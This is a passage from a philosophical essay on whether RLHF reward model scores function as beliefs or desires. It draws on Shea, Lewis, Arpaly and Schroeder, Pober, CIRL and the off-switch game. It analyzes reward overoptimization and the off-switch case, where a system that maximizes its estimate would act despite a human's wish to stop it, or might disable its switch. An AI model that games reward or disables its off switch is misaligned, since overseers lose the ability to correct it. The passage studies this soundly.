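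Flexibility is perhaps better sought in a reward model's internal features than in a single score, which belongs to one exact answer. Suppose one feature raises the score of any answer that names the current president. A policy could get the higher score with one word, a full paragraph or a sentence in Zulu. If developers blocked one wording, further training on the same reward model would favour another. This is closer to the intention about dinner, although the policy finds its alternatives by random sampling rather than by considering what is available. Ward's condition is only that the state can contribute to the outcome in different ways, so a feature like this arguably meets it.

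### What would satisfy a score?

Anyone can satisfy the order "close the door" by closing it, but it is much harder to say what would satisfy a score of 1.0 for answer A. If the score means "always give A", then even a perfectly trained policy disobeys it, because the policy still gives B 12% of the time. If it means "give A more often than before", the first update satisfies it, yet training continues. And if it means "give A 88% of the time", a developer who raises β from 0.3 to 1 changes the instruction to "give A 65% of the time", even though the score stays the same.

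A single score doesn't determine whether an answer becomes more or less likely. B scores 0.4, and its probability falls from 50% to 12% when the only other answer is A. If the only other answer were C, which scores −1.0, B's probability would rise from 50% to 99%. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same number to all the scores for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. So expressing either an instruction or a forecast takes at least two scores.

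A pair of scores does have a plausible satisfaction condition. The rule for the best policy implies that training should multiply the odds of A against B by exp(gap/β), whatever the starting odds and whatever other answers are available. With a gap of 0.6 and β at 0.3, the factor is 7.4, both for the policy that went from 10% to 45% and for the one that went from 50% to 88%. The pair could therefore mean "make A 7.4 times as likely, relative to B, as it was". Training can reach that condition, and the objective gives no incentive to go beyond it.

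The factor of 7.4 still depends on β, which is not part of the reward model. That doesn't necessarily stop the scores from being instructions. A honeybee's dance shows the direction of nectar relative to the sun, so the same dance sends other bees to different places in the morning and the afternoon. But the bees' use of the sun evolved together with the dance, whereas a developer can double β between one run and the next. It would be odd if doubling β changed the content of the scores while the reward model and the raters stayed the same. Millikan could accept such a change in the directive content, which on her account depends on what the consumer is supposed to do.

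### What explains the system's success

Shea distinguishes descriptive from directive content without requiring a separate producer and consumer. In his account, a system's task is an outcome that it produces reliably, partly because of natural selection, learning, the system's own survival or a designer's intention. A state inside the system has directive content if it contributes to the task by bringing about some condition. It has descriptive content if the fact that the condition holds contributes to the task in some other way. Roughly, a directive state is useful only if the condition doesn't already hold, and a descriptive state is useful only if it does.

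A state can pass both tests. When someone raises an arm, the brain's command to the arm is directive. Other parts of the brain use the same command to tense the legs and trunk in advance so the person doesn't topple. This works because the arm is about to rise, and it would work just as well if the signal had detected the movement instead of causing it. Shea concludes that the command also describes the arm as raised.

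We can treat the reward model, the learning algorithm and the policy as one system designed to give answers that people prefer. The gap between the two scores contributes to this task by making A more likely, so it has directive content. Giving A more often serves the task because people prefer A, and the scores did not cause that preference, so the gap also has descriptive content. Similarly, Shea says that the output of a network that sorts objects into boxes both describes an object as type A and directs the system to put it in box A.

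Another of Shea's examples supports the opposite conclusion. In one experiment, an animal had to respond to the colour of a display in some trials and to its motion in others. One brain state carried information about both, and the brain combined this with the current rule to produce a later state, which drove a response to the left or right. Shea gives the earlier state only descriptive content and the later one directive content, because the later state corresponds more closely to what the animal did.

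The learning algorithm also computes a later state by subtracting the penalty from an answer's score and comparing the result with the average. At the start of training, this gives −0.3 for B if the other answer is A, and +0.7 if the other answer is C. The sign shows which way B's probability will move, which the raw score of 0.4 can't show. By the reasoning in the animal case, the raw score would only be a description, and the instruction would first appear outside the reward model. This would support the view that scores are beliefs.

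Shea's account also allows a system to have one directive state for an end and another for the means, such as "get sugar" and "move the right hand". On that reading, the gap between two scores keeps its directive content, since it determines how far the odds should have moved by the end of training, while the later quantity directs each step. This seems the better description of a whole run, because the gap explains where the policy ends up and stays constant while the later quantity changes.

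Choosing which task to use is harder because, as Shea notes, the different sources of a task can conflict. When a rat learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres, it acquires a new task that does nothing for its survival. Developers design policy training to produce answers that people prefer, but the feedback that shapes the policy is the score. If learning defines the task, the task is to give answers that score well, whether or not people prefer them. The scores would then direct the policy without describing anything. The two tasks largely coincide while the reward model is accurate, but they diverge under overoptimization, when scores rise and quality falls.

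Developers gave the reward model its own task when they fitted it to raters' choices. Within that smaller system, raters' preferences explain why a score succeeds, and the score causes nothing, so it describes without directing. A score can therefore be a description in the reward model and an instruction in the larger system that contains it, much as a thermometer's reading becomes part of a control signal when an engineer wires the thermometer to a boiler.

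Even a clear instruction need not be a desire. A brain's command to an arm is directive, but it isn't a wish to raise the arm. Shea describes other features of human desires, and scores share some of them. Desires differ in strength, which helps to settle conflicts between them. Scores work similarly, since the policy can give only one answer at a time and the size of the gap between their scores affects which one it gives. People can also usually tell when they have what they wanted. The philosopher Imogen Dickie requires this of any directive state, though Shea does not. Training settles at 88%, but not because the reward model detects anything, since it gives A a score of 1.0 before, during and after training.

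Conditioned reinforcement in animals is a closer parallel to training a policy on predictions. If a light has repeatedly come on before food, a rat will learn to do things that turn the light on, even if no food follows while it is learning. Shea takes this as strong evidence that a state which at first only described the light as being on can come to direct the rat to turn it on. A reward model's scores also begin as predictions of something else and end up as targets. But the same rat both sees the light and acts to turn it on, whereas the reward model does nothing to raise its own scores, and the policy trained to raise them usually never receives them as input.

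## Predicted preferences used as evidence instead of as a target

A good waiter wants to serve Nora well, and learning that she drinks tea gives him a better idea of how to do it. Ordinary policy training has no similar aim, because the learning algorithm acts on the scores directly.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a design that works more like the waiter. It builds on an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from her behaviour. A robot that watches someone in the morning might infer that she wants coffee. If it adopted that goal, it would want coffee for itself, which wouldn't help her. The paper therefore gives the robot one fixed objective, to maximize reward for the human, and the robot has to learn what that requires.

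"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff. The human knows a parameter, θ, that determines how much each outcome is worth to her. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches what she does. The robot's belief about θ has mind-to-world fit, but its objective stays the same whatever it learns about her.

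In one of their examples, a robot helps a woman make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot expects her to make two staples only if θ is below 1/3, and she makes two staples. If every value of θ was equally likely at the start, the robot's belief is now spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Using that mean, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15. The robot therefore makes 90 staples.

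Because the robot learns from what she makes, she may have a reason not to make what she likes best. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, and if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. A robot that assumed she had made what she liked best would conclude that she liked the two items equally. Ordinary reward-model training cannot account for choices that people make in order to teach.

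### Acting or asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a robot that a human can switch off. The robot can act before she has a chance to stop it, propose an action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which it is.

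| | If the action is good for her (60%) | If it is bad for her (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Let her decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a system's goal is to maximize the estimate itself, acting scores 2 and being stopped scores 0, so it acts and treats her wish to stop it as an obstacle. If it instead treats the 2 as an estimate of what she would gain, it asks first, because asking avoids the 40% chance of losing 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the system assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to it being bad.

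Waiting is valuable only because her decision depends on what the action is worth. If lightning hit the switch 40% of the time, whatever the action's value, waiting would be worth 60% of 2, or 1.2, and the robot would do better to act. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting if e is below 0.4. But if the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, waiting would be better only if she were wrong less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a robot that estimates human preferences by machine learning, and likewise finds that if the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

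Designers can't avoid this problem by making a robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Their result also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

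Treating an estimate as evidence also doesn't always change what a system does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot in the office has nothing more to learn, its best policy is to act as though the mean of its belief were the truth. It makes the same 90 staples that it would if θ = 1/6 were its goal. Similarly, if we remove the option of asking from the table above, both systems act. To find out which way a system uses its estimate, we have to give it a chance to learn more, which ordinary policy training with a frozen reward model doesn't do.

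### When reward models disagree

A single score doesn't show how much evidence there is behind it. The 65% forecast for the Ramaphosa answer is a prediction that raters will disagree with each other, and the evidence for that prediction could be very strong. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for measuring the uncertainty in the scores themselves, and describes models that put an upper and a lower bound on each score. If the scores of 1.0 and 0.4 could each be off by 0.5, the gap between them could be anywhere from −0.4 to 1.6, and the forecast would be that between 40% and 83% of raters will choose Ramaphosa.

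Policy training on raw scores ignores that range. An answer that scores 1.4 beats one that scores 1.0, whether the 1.4 is based on thousands of similar comparisons or on none. This is riskier than acting on the mean in the office example, because that mean already accounted for every possible value of θ. Training also searches for high-scoring answers, and the highest-scoring of many answers will tend to be one that the reward model overrates, even if the model's errors average out to zero.

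One remedy is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models with different random starting points, and lower the score where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores. Suppose three reward models all score a familiar answer 1.0 but score a strange one 3.0, 1.0 and 0.2.

| Rule | Familiar answer | Strange answer |
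|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Lowest score | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The average favours the strange answer because of a single enthusiastic model, and the other two rules favour the familiar one. (The scores need a common zero before anyone can compare them like this, and the usual training doesn't supply one. *RewardUQ* describes training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.)

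Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, and trained ensembles of five smaller ones on its choices. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the choices to imitate disagreement between raters. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither of the cautious rules led to overoptimization, but averaging did if the data contained reversed choices. In policy training, the cautious rules needed a drift penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the policy's answers were noticeably worse. The experiments measured quality by the large reward model's scores, so they show that ensembles help a policy satisfy the source of the training data, whether or not that source is right.

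More recent work gives the amount of caution a firmer basis. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the rules in the table are versions or approximations of one formula:

cautious score = −β log(average of exp(−score/β))

When β is very large, this formula gives the average score, and when β is close to zero, it gives the lowest. With β at 0.3, the strange answer gets 0.5. But they also derive a formula with the opposite signs, which represents the same uncertainty and gives the strange answer 2.7, above the average of 1.4. This second formula comes from a standard way of treating policy training as probabilistic inference, in which the chance that an answer is excellent raises its score more than the chance that it is poor lowers it. So a system can fully represent its uncertainty about an answer and still favour that answer.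 The caution comes from a separate assumption that the true reward may be worse than the models' scores suggest.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes a single reward model that estimates its own reliability, and a training method that uses those estimates to reweight the policy's updates. This reduced exploitation of faulty scores on three preference datasets. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that another form of caution, keeping a policy close to its starting point while it learns from a fixed dataset, can make it exploit a reward model more in later training.

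### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement among reward models can reveal only errors they don't share. Five reward models trained on judgments from the raters who misjudged the hovering robot hand would probably agree that the clip deserves a high score. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared error like this. The scores would be the same if the clip really were that good.

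They also calculate how much shared error reduces the benefit of averaging. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. To find the rest of the error, someone has to check the answers by other means, such as a camera to the side of the robot hand. A stronger reward model could also serve as the check, but its own mistakes would look just like errors shared by all the others, so Afrin and Shihab recommend two independent checks. Developers who use ensembles in practice face the same limit. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for arranging items in ranked lists, subtracts a penalty for disagreement and notes that any bias common to all the models remains.

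Penalizing disagreement between reward models brings ordinary training only part of the way to the off-switch design. The policy has a better target, but it still learns to maximize a number, and a doubtful answer loses points without anyone finding out whether people would have liked it. Asking people for more comparisons where the reward models disagree is closer to what the robot does when it waits. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which clips to show people. But according to Afrin and Shihab, a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving found that for language models, choosing comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. *RewardUQ* found that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices, particularly in the starting model, which suggests that better uncertainty estimates are possible.

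### Desires that predict reward

The robot in the off-switch game has an aim that is separate from its predictions. Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and the brain, describes a learner whose desires are themselves a kind of prediction. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he considers agents that learn a model of the world, use it to plan, and learn to predict their own rewards in two ways. What Byrnes calls the reward model predicts the reward at a particular step. (Unlike the reward models in training from human feedback, it is part of the agent.) The value function predicts the total reward still to come. If Ines is queuing in the rain for opera tickets, her reward model might predict −1 for the next few minutes. If the opera is worth 9 to her, her value function would predict 8, and she stays in the queue.

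Byrnes associates desire with the value function. In *My AGI Threat Model*, the agent's goals are whatever its value function rates highly. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he treats learning new desires as roughly the same as updating that function. When someone tells him that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, his model of the world changes but his desires don't. When he tries a new activity and enjoys it, he wants to do it again.

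Byrnes compares the process that updates the value function to a little demon that edits the agent's desires. If the agent wants something to the extent of 10 points and it turns out to bring a reward of −5, the demon lowers the 10. So the value function is corrected to fit the facts, as a prediction is. Byrnes still counts it as desire, because the agent chooses plans that the value function rates highly. He uses "desire" for anything that leads an agent to do one thing instead of another when it is considering both.

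An agent of this kind learns its desires from reward but doesn't necessarily desire reward. A child who learns that sweets are rewarding comes to want sweets. If she later reads that certain brain signals accompany the pleasure, she doesn't automatically start to want the signals, because her desire for sweets already predicts the reward and there is no prediction error left to correct. The value function can also rate things that the source of the reward can't evaluate, such as the idea that the universe is infinite.

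Byrnes mentions learning from human feedback as a case in which the reward signal is itself entirely learned. A reward model trained on human comparisons therefore supplies the rewards that the demon uses, and any desires would be in the agent whose value function the demon edits. His account does not directly support calling the reward model's scores desires, but it does suggest that a learned prediction can be a desire if the agent that makes it also uses it to choose between plans.

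### Lewis on desire as belief

If a desire can be a prediction of reward, perhaps wanting something is just believing that it is good. The philosopher David Lewis argued against a precise version of this idea in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996). In its simplest form, everything is either good (value 1) or not good (value 0), and how much a rational person wants something always equals the probability she gives to its being good.

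Omar's choice of a record illustrates the problem. He is unsure whether he will buy the *Tosca* and whether buying it would be good, and he thinks all four combinations are equally likely. His probability that buying it would be good is therefore 0.5. In the decision theory that Lewis used, how strongly Omar wants to buy it is the value he expects given that he buys it, which is also 0.5, so at this point his desire equals his belief.

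Now a friend he trusts rules out one of the four combinations, the one in which he doesn't buy the record and buying it wouldn't be good. Buying it would be good in two of the remaining three, so his belief that it would be good rises to 67%. But the friend hasn't ruled out either of the combinations in which he buys it, and buying it is good in one of those two, so his desire is still 0.5. Lewis proved that, except in trivial cases, the belief and the desire can't stay equal through every rational change of belief.

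Huw Price replied that the strength of a desire should equal the probability that something is good on the supposition that it happens. For Omar that probability is 50% both before and after he talks to his friend, so the equality still holds. Lewis answered that this version amounts to giving every rational person the same fixed desire for the good, with beliefs settling only what would serve it. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit, 2004) suggests another reply. If what counts as good depends partly on a person's own state of mind, "buying it would be good" may not express the same proposition before and after the friend's news, and Lewis's proof works only if it does. Others object to Lewis's decision theory because it measures how welcome it would be to learn that Omar buys the record, and they would instead measure what buying it would bring about.

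The off-switch example has the same structure as Omar's case. The probability that the action is good for the person is 60%, but it rises to 100% if the robot waits and the action goes ahead, because she would have stopped a bad action. The robot can account for the value of waiting only if it uses the second probability, as Price's version does. It also has the one fixed desire that Lewis described, to serve her, and its beliefs determine which actions it favours. Its desire for a particular action can therefore follow its beliefs very closely without being a belief itself.

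Lewis's argument is weaker against a reward model, which doesn't revise its beliefs by ruling out possibilities. Even for an agent that does, he shows only that the strength of a desire can't always equal the probability of a single proposition about what is good. Someone can hold that a score both describes raters and directs the policy without claiming this equality, since the score's effect on the policy depends on β as well as on the forecast. Unless one of the replies works, Lewis does rule out the simplest way of merging the two roles, in which the probability that an answer is good would itself be the degree to which a rational system wanted to give it.

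## Reward theories of desire, and whose desire a score would be

A reward model never acts, so if desires are dispositions to act, it has none. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder instead define desire by its role in learning. As Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, they hold that to desire P intrinsically, or for its own sake, is "to constitute P as a reward". By "reward" they mean anything that triggers a particular kind of learning, as when a pupil learns to speak up more in class.

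Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer with a more experienced partner. The partner moves towards him, he takes a matching step back, and the partner smiles. If Juan's brain releases a learning signal in response to the smile, making him more likely to step back at the same moment next time, then the smile was a reward. On their theory, Juan wanted the smile, perhaps as an instance of the approval he wants for its own sake.

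Schroeder describes a lasting desire as a way of being organised. Juan is organised so that if he comes to represent his partner as approving, that representation will contribute to a learning signal. The desire is distinct from the signal, which lasts only a moment, because Juan still wants approval when he is asleep. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb with a switch, since the bulb is there whether or not anyone has turned it on.

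If Juan wants approval, he must have more than a disposition to do whatever wins it. An example by the philosopher Warren Quinn, which Smithies and Weiss discuss in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, shows why. Quinn imagines being in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees to be off, though not in order to hear anything. Smithies and Weiss add that this isn't a reflex, since the man will go into a room because he believes there is a radio in it, but not if he believes the radio is wired to explosives. If a desire is a disposition to do what one believes will bring something about, then he wants the radios on, which is hard to believe. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory he doesn't want them on, because a desire also requires the right connection to learning.

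Pober mentions a modified version of the man, whose reward system produces the right signal whenever he turns on a radio, but who is otherwise unchanged. Arpaly and Schroeder's definition seems to imply that this man wants radios on. Smithies and Weiss would deny it, because they think a desire disposes its owner to feel attracted to something. A reward model is in much the same position as the modified man, so anyone who sides with Smithies and Weiss can deny that it wants anything, unless it has feelings.

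Some evidence suggests that reward doesn't require pleasure. Tan's undergraduate thesis *Can Machines Have Desires?* (2019), which applies the reward theory to machines, cites a 1991 experiment on heroin users in hospital. The users pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine so small that they rated it worthless, but they wouldn't do so for salt water. They may still have felt drawn to the drug, so the experiment counts more against defining desire by pleasure than against Smithies and Weiss's view.

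According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel might want sunny days, as long as it could represent and learn in the right way. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, but on this theory a reward model's inability to act doesn't show that it wants nothing.

### From a dancer to a score

Suppose a reward model has an internal feature that adds 0.6 to the score when an answer names the current president. This accounts for the whole difference between the Ramaphosa answer, which scores 1.0, and "Jacob Zuma", which scores 0.4. If a policy gives each answer half the time, its average score is 0.7. When it names Ramaphosa, the feature raises the score to 0.3 above that average, and the learning algorithm makes the answer more likely. The feature corresponds to Juan's representation of the smile, and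 the 0.3 corresponds to his learning signal.

If the policy comes to name Ramaphosa every time, the average rises to 1.0 and the signal falls to zero. The feature still contributes, because without it the signal would be −0.6. Similarly, once Juan fully expects the smile, he learns nothing more from it, but he still wants it.

On this reading, the best candidate for a desire is the set of weights linking the feature to the score. The score is more like the lit bulb. The desire's content would be that the answer names the current president, which is a fact about the answer. A desire to please raters would require the network to represent what pleases them, and a standard reward model may not do that.

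The theory doesn't depend on how the link came about. Juan could have been born wanting approval or learned to want it. Butlin denies that supervised learning gives a network goals, but Arpaly and Schroeder ask only what a representation does in learning now. A link that developers created to forecast raters' choices could therefore qualify once its output drives the policy's learning.

Freezing the reward model slightly strengthens the case that it has intrinsic desires. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his earlier work, Schroeder counts a representation as an intrinsic desire if it can keep sending reward signals without continued association with representations of other things. Someone who cares about money only for what it buys would stop finding banknotes rewarding if shops stopped accepting them. Similarly, during fitting, the president feature would lose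 its effect on scores if raters stopped choosing such answers. Once developers freeze the model, the feature keeps its effect whatever raters choose. But this independence depends on the developers, who could start correcting the model again at any time.

The comparison works less well for aversion. Arpaly and Schroeder describe a punishment system that runs in parallel with the reward system, so wanting the Ramaphosa answer and being averse to the Zuma one would be different states. A reward model has a single scale with no fixed zero, and whether a score of 0.4 raises or lowers the probability of "Jacob Zuma" depends on how the policy's other answers score. We can't tell from the weights whether the model wants one answer or is averse to the other.

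### Received and expected reward

Arpaly and Schroeder would probably object to this application, because they deny that a prediction can be a desire. On their account, the brain's reward system tracks current reward and the reward predicted to come next, and the learning signal depends on the difference. They identify desires with the part that registers current reward. The other part makes predictions, which are true or false, and they think desires are neither. Registering current reward can't be mistaken in this way, because the amount of reward a person receives just is the amount their reward system registers.

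A reward model's score doesn't fit neatly on either side of this division. Suppose the model gives "Jacob Zuma" a score of 2.0, although raters would nearly always reject it. The score is wrong as a forecast of the raters' judgments, but it can't be wrong as a reward, because 2.0 is the reward the policy receives in training. Arpaly and Schroeder objected to treating a prediction of reward as a desire, whereas this score predicts raters' judgments and determines the reward.

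Pober thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong half of the reward system. He imagines Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child and buys one years later. Homer's mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Pober also imagines Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them to please her host, and loves them. If desires depend on the reward received, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer didn't want the Milky Way. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it, and that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken. Pober thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and that Marge wanted frog legs only after tasting them.

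In his revised theory, to desire something is for one's reward system to expect it to be rewarding; merely believing that it will be isn't enough. His main argument is about timing. Homer's desire is supposed to explain why he bought the bar, but the reward, or lack of it, came after he bit into it, so only the expectation came early enough to motivate him.

To answer the worry about truth and falsity, Pober draws on the philosopher Bence Nanay and locates the difference between belief and desire in what the owner should do with a representation, not in what it says about the world. The belief that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and the desire that it be sunny represent the same weather, so a desire can share its content with a prediction. (Carruthers, too, holds that desires can be incorrect.)

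The dispute makes a practical difference in cases of addiction. Pober, Arpaly and Schroeder all interpret drugs as distorting the system's expectations of reward, so that it keeps overestimating how rewarding the next dose will be. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Arpaly and Schroeder's book, *In Praise of Desire*, repeats their comparison of two parents who leave infants in a freezing car overnight, one to take cocaine and the other to watch a football match. Most people judge the first a little less harshly. Arpaly and Schroeder can explain this by saying that the parent's behaviour makes his desire for the drug look stronger than it is. Pober thinks this explanation fails because the inflated expectation is part of the desire, though addicts may have some other excuse.

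Pober's theory allows a prediction to be a desire, but only if it predicts reward to the one who desires. A reward model's forecast is like the waiter's knowledge that Nora likes tea, since nothing good happens to the model when raters choose the Ramaphosa answer. The nearest thing to a reward in its own training is a fall in the loss, but its score doesn't forecast that loss. The loss depends on how well the model forecast the raters' choice, so the model would do just as well with raters who reliably chose bad answers.

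Some learning algorithms include a value network, which learns alongside the policy to predict from an unfinished answer what the finished answer will score. Before the policy names anyone, the value network predicts 0.7, because half the answers score 1.0 and half score 0.4. When the policy writes "Cyril", the prediction rises to 1.0. The increase of 0.3 makes the policy more likely to write "Cyril" there in future. The final score of 1.0 then matches the prediction, so there is nothing left to learn. The monkeys in the juice experiments came to respond to the light instead of the juice in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues started their value network from the weights of their reward model, so a network that had learned to predict people's choices went on to predict reward.

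The value network meets Pober's definition much better than the reward model does, but his argument about timing applies to it only in part. Its prediction comes before the reward, as Homer's did. However, in the usual set-up the policy doesn't use that prediction when choosing a word. The algorithm uses it only afterwards, to change the policy. So the prediction can't get the policy to write "Cyril" this time in the way that Homer's expectation got him to buy the bar.

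In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, Haas defends the theory that to desire something is to assign it either reward or expected value, without necessarily being aware of doing so. This covers desires for means as well as ends. Someone who wants coffee assigns expected value to grinding the beans, though only drinking the coffee may be rewarding. The word "Cyril" is like the grinding, because the reward model gives its score only at the end. Haas would therefore find something desire-like in both the reward model's scores and the value network's predictions, if a single subject assigned both.

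All three theories assume that whatever supplies the reward also settles what the learner wants. De Font-Reaulx argues in his lecture slides *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) that this is not true of people. He compares reward signals to the signals from the retina that help someone judge how far away a tree is, where the judgement is about the tree rather than the retina. Likewise, the pleasant taste of a doughnut is evidence that the doughnut is worth having, and someone can come to want it less by reading that it contains 600 calories. If a policy learned from scores in this way, it would want good answers, and the scores would only be evidence about which answers were good. But the ordinary learning algorithm gives the policy no separate target for the scores to be evidence about. Any such target would have to form inside the policy during training, so researchers would have to look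 for it there.

### Three possible owners

Juan's brain contains the representation of the smile, the signal, and the habits that the signal changes. In policy training these are in different networks, so even someone who accepts a reward theory has to decide whose desire the score would be.

The reward model has the representation of the answer and the link to the score. Tan also points out, about cases like Juan's, that the theory requires a learning signal but doesn't require learning to follow. So the reward model's fixed weights don't rule out desire, even though only the policy's weights change. However, Tan says that the signal must arise within the one who has the desire, as a potential for that individual to learn, and the reward model's scores create a potential for something else to learn. An examiner who marks to an official scheme can have a large effect on what students learn,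 and every mark depends on how she represents their answers, but she might still not care whether any of them gets the answers right. If driving somebody else's learning were enough for desire, she would have to want whatever the scheme rewards.

The policy, which engineers call the agent, has an advantage over the reward model because it does the learning. But the theory requires the learner's own representation of P to contribute to the signal, and the policy's representation of its answer plays no part in computing the score. Tan describes a 2001 experiment in which researchers played rats a tone and then stimulated the dopamine cells in their brains. The hearing areas of the rats' brains reorganised to process that tone better, but not when the researchers blocked the dopamine. The rats learned, but the researchers' stimulation produced the signal, not the rats' representation of the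 tone. Arpaly and Schroeder's definition therefore gives us no reason to say that the rats wanted to hear it. The policy is in a similar position, because the reward model produces the signal it learns from.

The policy has a stronger claim to desires if we count the value network as part of it, and some designs build the two as one network with two outputs. The learner would then have its own expectations of reward, as Pober requires. But these expectations are no longer used once training ends. The finished policy still tends to name Ramaphosa, but without any reward or expected reward. In that respect it is like Quinn's man with the radios. Arpaly and Schroeder can't say that the policy wants to name Ramaphosa, though someone who thinks that desires are dispositions to act may well say so.

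The combined training system, made up of the reward model, the learning algorithm and the policy, meets the theory's conditions, because its representation of the answer contributes to a signal that changes its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* offers a precedent for assigning a desire to a whole system when the state itself is in one part. It discusses simulated characters whose goals are sentences in a text file, which a program passes to a language model to plan the character's day. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident of its simulated town and asked them what activities they would like. The paper treats the sentence as the desire, but the character wants the party, not the file or the language model.

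The sentence guides what the characters do next, whereas a training score only changes what the policy will tend to do later. Even so, the combined system does better than its parts on theories that define desire by more than one feature. It meets more of the usual criteria because the reward model has a role in learning and the policy produces action. *What desires are, and are not* (2017) criticises Arpaly and Schroeder's theory as neither necessary nor sufficient for desire, and proposes a list of criteria that are together enough for a clear case, though none is required or enough alone. Still, nothing in the combined system obviously corresponds to the pleasure Nora takes in the thought of tea, or to the way her mind keeps going back to it.

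### What counts as one learner

The combined system can own a desire only if it is one learner and not several machines working in sequence. Engineers usually treat the reward model as part of the policy's environment, but this doesn't show that the reward model is outside the owner of a desire, because a person can be divided in the same way. *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the human brain's reward system can be viewed as a special part of the environment whose output the brain's learning system tries to maximize. Haas notes that even parts of an agent's body often count as environment. If we divided Juan this way, his dopamine cells would be outside the learner, but the desire for approval would still be his.

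Haas also describes a difference between animals and machines that counts against the combined system having desires of its own. Nobody awards an animal points for eating an apple, so the animal has to turn the taste into a reward itself. In machine learning, researchers design the reward to communicate what they want the system to achieve, which suggests that the desire is theirs and the scores only pass it on. A defender of the combined system could reply that parents also shape what their children find rewarding, and the children still end up with desires of their own. That is a fair point, but a child keeps those desires when her parents are away, whereas the policy can't reward itself once developers remove the reward model.

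Juan's parts are also more closely connected than those of a training system. When he sees his partner smile, the same perception can trigger the signal and guide his next step. By contrast, the policy and the reward model represent the answer separately, and their representations can conflict. The policy might produce "Jacob Zuma" because its information is out of date, while the reward model has learned that he left office. If one person had both states, we would say she was confused about who the president was. With two networks, it seems more natural to say that the reward model is right and the policy is wrong.

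Developers can also use one frozen reward model to train ten policies in ten data centres. Either there are ten combined systems that share the reward model, each with its own desire, or there is one very large system. The first description seems better, because what one policy learns doesn't affect the other nine. On that description, though, a developer who replaces the reward model halfway through a run has either changed what a system wants or ended one system and started another, and the reward theories don't determine which.

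After training, a company usually releases the policy without the reward model or the learning algorithm, so the system that combined all three no longer exists. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, any desire that system had for answers that name the current president is gone too, although the policy still gives those answers.

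## Whether being optimized against can turn a predictor into a desirer

When developers train a policy against a frozen reward model, the reward model's weights stay the same but the answers it scores change, as in the earlier example of a policy that learned to write 900 words. A reward model that slightly overrates a confident tone does little harm at first, because the policy's answers differ in many other ways. Training then reinforces anything that raises the score, so the confident tone becomes common.

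### Harder search against a fixed scorer

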